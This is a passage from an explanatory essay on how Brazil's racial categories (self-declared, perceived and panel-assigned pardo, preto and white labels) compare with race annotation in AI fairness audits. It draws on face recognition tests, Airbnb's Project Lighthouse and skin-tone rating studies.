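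The gap between whites and pardos is less likely to be due to chance, because both groups are large in Brazil. It could still come from the videos, since Diano and colleagues warn that the amount and quality of footage may vary across regions and groups. Software that handled all faces equally well would still recognise white politicians more often if they had better cameras. To separate the effects of video quality and the software, a researcher could rate each frame's blur, lighting and angle without using face recognition, then compare groups on frames of similar quality. Testing more models would show whether the gap is specific to this one.

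### How often candidates change their race

Diano and colleagues say that self-declared labels significantly reduce annotation noise. These labels do remove disagreement between annotators, but many politicians declare different races at different elections.

CNN (2021) and the political scientist Andrew Janusz, writing in The Conversation (2021), counted such changes at the 2020 local elections. Brasil de Fato (2022) looked at federal deputies elected in 2022. Portal AZ's *De 2022 para 2026, 786 candidatos mudam declaração de raça ao TSE* (2026) gives early counts for the 2026 elections, and Diário do Nordeste's *Sete deputados estaduais e dois federais mudam declaração de cor ou raça* (2026) does so for the north-eastern state of Ceará.

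| Election | People counted | Had declared another race before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Candidates who had run before | one in four (over 43,400) | CNN |
| 2020 | 28,764 winners who declared preto or pardo | 16% (4,580) | The Conversation |
| 2022 | 135 federal deputies who declared preto or pardo | 19% (26, all previously white) | Brasil de Fato |
| 2026 | First 17,413 candidates registered | 4.5% (786) | Portal AZ |
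| 2026 | Candidates in Ceará | nearly 10% (58) | Diário do Nordeste |

The 2026 percentages look low partly because they include first-time candidates, who had no earlier declaration to change. The one-in-four figure is the best guide to how stable the labels are. At that rate, nearly 1,300 of the 5,103 politicians in UFPR-PEs would have been in a different racial group at an earlier election.

That rate is not unusual for Brazil, since Miranda found a similar one over nine months in the employment survey.

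### Does campaign money explain the changes?

Candidates have had to declare their race since 2014, and since 2020 their answer has affected campaign funding. Ferreira and Bussinguer (2024) explain in *Autodeclaração racial e efetividade da política pública de ação afirmativa* that a rule introduced in 2020 required parties to give preto and pardo candidates public campaign money and airtime in proportion to their numbers. Candidates only had to declare one of those categories to qualify. Parties can also gain, because votes for black candidates count double when the authorities calculate each party's share of public funds between 2022 and 2030, according to Diário do Nordeste.

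If money had caused most of the changes in 2020, far more candidates should have moved towards preto and pardo than away from them. CNN found that more than 17,300 candidates moved from white to preto or pardo, and about 14,500 moved the other way. The difference of about 2,800 is only 6% of all changes. The counts of winners look more lopsided because they leave out winners who had switched to white.

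Candidates who consistently declared white and then switched when the rule took effect best fit a financial motive. CNN identified about 360 people who had declared white at two or three elections between 2014 and 2018 and switched to preto or pardo in 2020. They account for under 1% of the changes, though this count excludes candidates who had run only once before. One of the 360 or so, Marcio Souza, may also have had other reasons. He switched to preto after declaring white at two elections, and told CNN that he owed it to his origins and had received no financial benefit. He explained the choice by describing his parents' colour and ancestry, which suggests that these categories have something to do with descent.

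The funding rule probably influenced some candidates and parties, but it explains only a minority of the changes. Since 2024, the electoral authorities have checked declarations that contradict earlier ones. PB Agora's *Três candidatos da PB mudam autodeclaração de cor, são notificados* (2026) reports that three candidates in the state of Paraíba had to explain their changes. This scrutiny may push some politicians back towards white. Terra's *Após polêmica por se autodeclarar pardo, ACM Neto muda autodeclaração racial* (2026) describes a candidate for governor of Bahia who switched from pardo to white after a controversy over his earlier answer. In Ceará, five of the nine sitting deputies who changed their declarations also went from pardo to white, although the most common change nationally was from white to pardo.

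### Who fills in the form?

Some of the declarations were not made by the candidates themselves. In *Entre o espelho e a fotografia*, a doctoral thesis on race in Brazilian elections, Almeida (2025) points out that candidates, their aides or party officials may complete the registration form, and that the records do not reliably show who did.

A state deputy in Ceará declared herself white in 2016 and 2018, parda in 2020, white in 2022, parda in 2024 and white in 2026. She told Diário do Nordeste that her aides filled in the form and that she had not known about the earlier changes. Macia (2026), in *Deputado se diz "preto" em registro de candidatura*, reports that a federal deputy blamed a typing error for his registration as preto. He had already changed from white to pardo after the funding rule was introduced.

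Vanderlan Cardoso, a senator who ran for mayor of Goiânia in 2020, gave a similar explanation for his change. He told a newspaper that the person who completed his form in 2018 "considered that I'm White", and that the person who did it in 2020 thought he was pardo. If so, both labels were assigned by observers who knew him, much like proxy responses in the census. Politicians have a reason to blame an aide for an awkward change, so these accounts may not all be true. But another candidate told CNN that her party had recorded her as white against her wishes, and she later had the record changed to parda.

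A researcher could measure how much the unstable labels matter for UFPR-PEs by rerunning the analysis with each politician's previous declaration. If the gaps stayed about the same, the instability would be a minor problem.

### What a panel made of the politicians' photographs

Even a stable, honest declaration may differ from how other people see the candidate. Ferreira and Bussinguer showed five people the official ballot photographs of the 135 federal deputies who had declared themselves preto or pardo in 2022. The five acted as a simulated quota panel, following most of the federal rules and deciding by majority. They confirmed only 26 of the 135 declarations and classed 108 deputies as white, 76 of them unanimously, and one as "other".

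Of the 108, 102 had declared themselves pardo and six preto. The 135 therefore included at most 129 pardos, so the panel must have classed at least 79% of the pardo deputies as white. In the 1995 survey, interviewers classed only 20% of self-declared pardos as white.

Ferreira and Bussinguer conclude that self-declaration alone does not direct the money to the people it is meant for. Their result is a reason for concern, but five people looking at photographs cannot establish how Brazilians in general see these deputies. All five called themselves preto or pardo, although the federal rules require panels to be diverse in colour. The panel also accepted a much smaller share of people than the panels in the 2024 national job competition, which accepted most quota candidates in every state. The deputies may have looked whiter than the job candidates, or this panel may have applied a stricter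 standard.

Other comparisons found similar results. Almeida compared students' ratings of photographs of candidates for federal deputy in 2014, 2018 and 2022 with the candidates' own declarations. The two agreed considerably, but the ratings made the candidates look whiter as a group, mainly because students classed many self-declared pardos as white. Almeida attributes the mismatches more to regional differences than to strategic declarations. He also found larger racial gaps in schooling, wealth and campaign funding with the students' labels than with the declarations, as Telles and Lim had with interviewers' labels. Jornal de Brasília's *Um em cada três candidatos à Câmara se declara preto ou pardo* (September 2026) reported that researchers had classed as white 1,331 lower-house candidates who declared themselves preto or pardo.

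In a face recognition test, mismatches on this scale could hide a real gap in error rates. Suppose the software makes errors on 1% of people who look white and 3% of people who look pardo. If 20% of self-declared pardos look white, as in 1995, the error rate for self-declared pardos is 2.6%. If 79% look white, the rate falls to 1.4%, and the test finds a gap of only 0.4 percentage points between self-declared pardos and whites, instead of 2.

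The results on the hard frames in UFPR-PEs do not fit that prediction. Pardos did about as badly as pretos, but a group of mostly white-looking people should have scored close to whites. The politicians in the benchmark may look less white than the 135 federal deputies, or the panel may have been unusually strict. The gap may also come from the quality of the videos and have little to do with looks.

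## Where does the comparison between census and annotation hold, and where does it fail?

A census counts a population and records how people identify. A quota panel decides who is eligible for a reserved job or university place. An annotator sorts people into groups so that an auditor can compare a system's errors across them. These purposes can require different labels. The election records correctly list a deputy as pardo if he declared himself pardo, even if all five members of Ferreira and Bussinguer's simulated panel saw him as white. Whether an audit should count him as pardo depends on how the system might harm him.

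If a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write that they are pardo, the auditor needs self-classification, because what those people write is the chatbot's only information about their race. Other labels fit better when a person or a camera causes the harm.

### When people discriminate on sight

A host who turns away a guest because of her race acts on what he thinks her race is, without knowing what she would tell a census. Perceived race is therefore the better label for measuring this kind of discrimination. Telles and Lim made a similar argument for preferring interviewers' labels when studying pay.

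The home-rental company Airbnb uses perceived race in Project Lighthouse, which it launched in 2020 with civil rights and privacy organisations. The company does not ask users their race, and HKS Spotlight, a collection of case studies, notes that it therefore struggled to measure whether its policies against discrimination worked. *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2022) sets out the method, which covers only guests in the United States:

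1. Airbnb counts how many of each guest's booking requests hosts accepted and rejected. Software blurs the counts until each guest shares the same figures with others, and replaces the account number with a random one.
2. An outside research partner receives each guest's first name and profile photo, in a file encrypted so that Airbnb cannot open it.
3. People working for the partner record the race they perceive from the name and photo.
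4. Airbnb adds the perceived races to the blurred counts and deletes the random numbers. If everyone with the same counts also has the same perceived race, software changes somebody's race at random, so that an insider who knows a guest's booking history cannot work out the label.

Airbnb requires the partner to use human judgement. It held that algorithms that infer race from faces needed more scrutiny from its civil rights and privacy partners, and it found in early research that guessing race from surnames and addresses was too inaccurate. The random changes in step 4 deliberately introduce labelling errors to protect guests. If these errors are unrelated to acceptance, they also make the measured gap somewhat smaller than the real one.

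The first results came from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests made in 2021, according to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). Guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024). The company says the gap nearly halved, from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The improvement looks smaller if we count failures instead. Guests perceived as Black failed to book 1.46 times as often as guests perceived as white in 2021, and 1.37 times as often in 2023.

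Hosts' prejudice may not explain the whole gap. The success rate includes instant bookings, which no host has to approve. Guests perceived as Black or Latino were also less likely to have reviews from earlier stays, and guests without reviews succeed less often. Comparing only guests with similar reviews could hide part of the discrimination, since some guests may lack reviews because earlier hosts rejected them. Sant'Anna and colleagues found the same problem with adjusting wages for education.

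The partner's staff may also know more than the host did. They see a guest's name and photo, but Airbnb has changed when hosts see the photo. If a host decides before seeing the photo, the appropriate label is the race people infer from the name alone.

The annotators should also share the hosts' ideas about race. An American might see Marina, the imaginary woman from Belém, as Latina, while a host in São Paulo might see her as white. A Brazilian version of the project would need Brazilian annotators, preferably from the same regions as the hosts.

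Perceived race is also a suitable label for generated faces. If an image generator draws nearly every doctor as white, the harm comes from what viewers see, so their judgement is the right standard and not just a substitute for the missing self-description. Viewers in different countries may still classify the same face differently. A face labelled Latino in an American audit could be white, pardo or preto to Brazilians.

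### When cameras and software fail

A face recognition system can fail for reasons only loosely related to race, such as how much light the skin reflects, how good the photograph is, or whose faces the developer used for training. Recent tests for the US government have measured skin reflectance directly.

Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two kiosks meant to photograph travellers. The Department of Homeland Security funded the work. Each of 624 volunteers used both kiosks, and the researchers measured the lightness of the skin at their temples with a colormeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin in a standard way and records its colour. The first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of two people, and the second failed with 44.

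The second kiosk failed for 4.0% of volunteers who called themselves White and 9.4% of those who called themselves Black. Failure rates varied more by measured skin lightness, from zero in one of the lighter bands to 17.7% in the darkest. Adding race to a statistical model that already included skin lightness, glasses, head coverings and age did not improve the model enough to justify keeping race in it.

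The researchers then ran free face-detection programs on the first kiosk's pictures to look for the cause. An older program, of the kind the second kiosk used, had an estimated 0.28% chance of missing a face with the lightest skin and a 24.34% chance with the darkest, other things being equal. It missed only 0.32% of faces in posed photographs taken under controlled conditions. A newer program missed none in either set of pictures.

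An audit by self-declared race would have found this problem but not its cause. Two Brazilian sisters with the same skin tone would have had about the same risk of failure, even if one called herself parda and the other branca. The test does not rule out a separate effect of race, because there were only 44 failures and the researchers had to merge everyone except Black and White volunteers into "Other". That group included people who had identified as multiracial, so the test gives no separate result for the volunteers most comparable to pardos.

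Missed faces can also damage the audit itself. Schumann and colleagues warn that automatic image-labeling programs often have to detect the face first. If the detector misses many dark-skinned people, those people get no label and drop out of the comparison.

After the software finds a face, it must match it, and the two kinds of matching error may have different causes. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) summarises two earlier studies. In one, African-American subjects had more false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, and skin tone did not explain the difference. In the other, they had more false non-matches, in which the software fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. Poor capture of less reflective skin explained this difference better than race did, though not with every camera.

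The racial differences in the National Physical Laboratory's audit were in false matches, so sorting its subjects by skin tone might have missed the cause. Training data are another possible cause, since an earlier study found that algorithms performed better on the demographic group they were trained on. A racial label could help because it carries some information about facial features as well as skin. Pardo would be a crude one, because it covers people whose features come from very different mixtures of African, Indigenous and European ancestry.

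Lighting also accounts for part of the difference between groups in how well software recognises the same person. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) compared how strongly software matched two pictures of the same woman, for Caucasian and African American women. Balancing the brightness of the faces between the groups reduced a standard measure of the distance between their scores by up to 57.6%, and scores improved for both groups.

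The results also depend on the product. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test for the US General Services Administration in which 3,991 people tried five services that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The services' average rates of wrongful rejection ranged from 10.5% to 53.1%. One rejected Black participants, and people with the four darkest Monk skin tones, at rates too high to fall within its margin of error. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants unusually rarely. The best service showed no difference outside its margin of error, but that margin was 4.5 percentage points either way, so it could still have performed moderately worse for some groups.

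Participants in that study reported their own race and skin tone. Both labels indicated the same problem with the first service, but they don't establish which was closer to the cause. A rejection could also come from any stage, including the identity document check.

Even good systems can leave a small gap between groups that is hard to interpret. DHS tested the document and face check used by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) at US airports with more than 1,600 volunteers. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the check worked over 99% of the time, with no significant variation by race or skin tone. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports separate figures for face matching, which succeeded more than 99% of the time for self-identified white volunteers and 98% of the time for Black volunteers. Both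 accounts can be right, because chance could easily produce a gap this small. If each group had 500 people, for example, face matching would have failed for about five white volunteers and ten Black volunteers. But if the difference is real, it would affect many people at an airport with millions of passengers.

Sirotin (2022) reports that in the same agency's wider testing programme, the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the median system missed its target for volunteers with darker skin. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the US standards institute's ongoing comparison of algorithms, measures differences between regions of the world. Comparing regions avoids deciding who is pardo, but it would group all Brazilians together and so could not reveal a gap among them.

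### Can annotators replace a colormeter?

Most image collections include no measurements of people's skin, so auditors rely on annotators to judge skin tone. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) tested how closely such judgements match measured skin tone. They showed 1,523 raters photographs of eight people whose skin they had measured with a colormeter. Four of the people identified as Black and four as White. Half the raters used the Monk scale and half a new ten-step scale based on skin measurements.

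At the same measured skin lightness, raters of every race placed Black subjects about two steps darker than White subjects on both scales. On the Monk scale, every image of a White subject had an average rating lighter than tone 5, and every image of a Black subject had one darker than tone 5, although some Black and White subjects had about equally light skin. The colours in the photographs do not explain this split, because the image measurements showed no such separation by race.

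The raters nevertheless agreed well with each other, with intraclass correlations on the Monk scale between 0.81 and 0.89, depending on the camera. This supports Barrett and colleagues' suspicion that annotators agree about faces partly because they guess the person's race. However, the test used only eight faces, and only some of them could be paired with a face of the other race and similar skin tone, so a larger test might find a bias of a different size.

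Annotators corrected for most of the difference between cameras. One device's images were 21.7 units darker than another's on a lightness scale of 0 to 100, but this changed ratings on the Monk scale only as much as a 2.4-unit difference in actual skin lightness would have. Human ratings may therefore be less affected by bad lighting than pixel measurements are, but more affected by the subject's race.

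People show a similar bias when they rate themselves. In a separate study of 1,747 people, at the same measured skin lightness, those who called themselves White chose tones about 1.2 steps lighter on the Monk scale than those who called themselves Black. The self-reported skin tones in the identity-check study by Fatima and colleagues may therefore partly reflect the participants' racial identities.

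An auditor who suspects that a camera works less well on dark skin should measure skin tone with a meter where possible. Annotators' skin-tone ratings fit better when the harm comes from other people's perceptions, because a host or police officer, like an annotator, may see a Black person's skin as darker than the meter reading.

### Enumerators, interviewers, panels and annotators

The people who record or assign racial labels work under very different conditions. The table describes those conditions for the 2022 census, the 1995 Datafolha survey, the 2025 federal rules for quota panels and common practice in image labelling.

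| | Census enumerators | Survey interviewers | Quota panels | Image annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | count people by declared identity | compare two classifications | allot reserved jobs | form groups for comparing errors |
| Who decides | the resident, or a relative on her behalf | the interviewer | the panel, by majority, with an exception for split votes on appeal | one annotator, a majority or a model |
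| What they see | should not judge by looks | a person, with dress and some speech | a person in a filmed session, who may not argue her case | usually one or a few photographs |
| Shared norms | Brazilian, with varied ideas of the five words | Brazilian, mostly white and well educated | people living in Brazil, of mixed colour and gender | one country or several |
| Number of raters | none; usually one resident answers for all | one, with a committee for doubtful cases | five, then three on appeal | often one to three, sometimes 25 |
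| Training | how to ask and record | how to classify by census category | a course on racial equality and racism | from little to a detailed guide |
| Stakes for the person | no direct effect | no direct effect | a job | usually no direct effect |
| Right of appeal | her own answer stands, if she gave it | none | yes | usually none |

Panel decisions carry the highest stakes, which is why candidates can appeal them. The person in a photograph usually does not know that anyone has labelled her. Airbnb is a partial exception, since its help page tells users about the labelling and has a section for those who don't want the company to use their information.

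An annotator's mistake does little harm to the person labeled, but many mistakes in the same direction can hide a fault in the AI system that affects that person's whole group. Auditors can also record disagreement, such as three annotators in ten seeing Marina as white, whereas a panel must either accept or reject her for a job.

Census interviewers and crowd annotators differ more in their shared norms than the table suggests. Brazilian interviewers grew up with words such as *moreno* and pardo, even if they drew the line between pardo and white differently in Salvador and São Paulo. A crowd worker in Manila or Budapest would have to learn the category from a written definition, and IBGE's definition of parda gives almost no guidance on appearance. These workers might agree with one another because they had read the same instruction, but still not agree with Brazilians.

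### Are enumerators raters at all?

One objection to the whole comparison is that the census contains almost no observer classification, because enumerators are supposed to record the answer they are given, though some break the rules and guess. When a million people move from white to pardo between two censuses, they may have changed how they see themselves or how willing they are to say it. An auditor can't use that shift to judge how consistently annotators label the race of strangers in photographs.

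The objection is right about the census, and most of the history of the pardo category concerns self-classification and the statistical office's rules. But interviewers, employers and quota panels classify other people, which resembles annotation.

The comparison holds if we replace enumerators with these observers, but less evidence supports it. No large published test in Brazil has had several independent observers classify the same people as pardo, white or preto. Studies of AI annotation provide better evidence on this point because several people often label the same image.

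Few researchers have drawn the comparison directly. Diano and colleagues used Brazil's categories in a face recognition test, and Matias and colleagues, mostly based at the University of São Paulo, studied how annotators rate skin tone. Neither group tested whether lessons from Brazil's interviewers and panels also apply to annotators. Ferreira and Bussinguer came closest to linking the two fields when they applied panel rules to ballot photographs, but they were studying campaign money. A direct test would have trained panel members and crowd workers classify the same faces, and ask the people pictured to classify themselves.

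### Which Brazilian findings carry over?

Annotators, like census interviewers, should agree less on intermediate racial categories, since the people who checked the LAION-400M labels had the same kind of trouble with Latino as interviewers had with pardo. The amount of disagreement may differ, however. Photographs remove clues that might have helped interviewers, but annotators who see the same picture judge the same evidence.

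Observers may also agree with each other about a person's race but disagree with the person's own classification, as Ferreira and Bussinguer's panel did for many of the deputies. An audit that reports only agreement between annotators cannot show this mismatch.

The comparison holds for systematic disagreement too, although the pattern differs. Interviewers in 1995 gave lighter labels to educated pardos. Cook and colleagues' raters gave Black subjects darker tones than measurement justified. The raters' own race had a smaller effect, with Black raters choosing tones about a third of a step lighter than White raters did. In both cases the errors are systematic, so adding more annotators of the same kind would make the average more precise but not more accurate.

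In both fields, the way a question is asked affects the answers. IBGE's confirmation question probably removed many people from the amarela category, and people rated their own skin 0.7 steps lighter when the Monk scale was shown on a white background instead of a grey one. With the new scale, the difference was 1.1 steps. The background affected what people saw, whereas IBGE's question told them what a word meant, but either could change someone's category without any change in her skin.

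The effect of class is much less certain to carry over to annotation. A tightly cropped face hides most of the clues to status that interviewers and employers had, though some remain, such as make-up, dental work or a professional portrait. Airbnb's partner also sees a first name. Annotators may not whiten educated people as much as interviewers did, but an auditor who uses whole profiles has more reason to check for whitening than one who uses cropped faces.

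The comparison mostly fails for strategic declaration. A candidate can gain campaign money or a reserved job by calling himself pardo, but an annotator gains nothing by giving a stranger that label. Annotators have different incentives, such as finishing quickly if they are paid by the task. Strategic declaration does affect an audit that takes its labels from election records, as Diano and colleagues' test did.

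Annotation also has no direct equivalent to people changing how they identify over decades, because the label on an old photograph stays the same unless someone replaces it. But observers' standards can change, as those of the AmericasBarometer interviewers probably did. If a company labels one set of images today and another in ten years, a change in its audit results could come from the annotators, the people pictured or the system.

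### Should anyone label race from faces?

Some critics object to the labels even when they are consistent. Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness research often treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, which can draw attention away from the institutions that treat people unequally. Khan and Stinson describe race as socially constructed, with no stable definition. Asking annotators to pick one of seven races for every face makes the categories look like facts about the faces, and a classifier trained on their answers can apply the same categories to millions of people who never agreed to it. A government or company could use the same classifier for surveillance.

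Brazil offers some support for the worry that official categories become established. The census term pardo came into wider everyday use between Datafolha's two surveys, though the surveys do not show that the census caused this. People also do not always adopt official labels, since most pardos still do not consider themselves negro.

Defenders of labelling reply that finding unequal treatment requires comparing groups. Suppose a kiosk fails on 18% of the darkest-skinned 5% of travellers and on 0.5% of everyone else. An airport might accept the overall failure rate of 1.4% without noticing the disparity. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) gives a measured example, in which face recognition software had an overall false positive rate of 28.4% but rates from 20.2% to 35.2% across racial groups.

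Brazil left colour out of its 1970 census. The omission did not make colour matter less to employers, but it means nobody can use that census to compare the schooling or income of whites, pardos and pretos.

The reply is strong where people discriminate by race, because an audit of such discrimination has to record race in some form. It is weaker as a defence of every method of labelling. Khan and Stinson themselves used FairFace's race labels, but called them "observed race" to show where they came from. Airbnb used human judges, separated their answers from users' accounts and kept the joined data for only 30 days. These precautions do not answer the objection that the categories oversimplify people, but they limit what anyone can do with the labels later. A classifier that can assign a race to any new photograph is riskier, even if its makers built it to find bias.

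An auditor investigating a camera fault can sometimes avoid the dispute over racial categories by measuring skin reflectance. The kiosk test traced the fault to an old face detector, and explaining it did not require racial categories. Measuring skin would not have worked for Airbnb, because a host who rejects guests he thinks are Black is not responding to skin reflectance alone and may have decided from a name.
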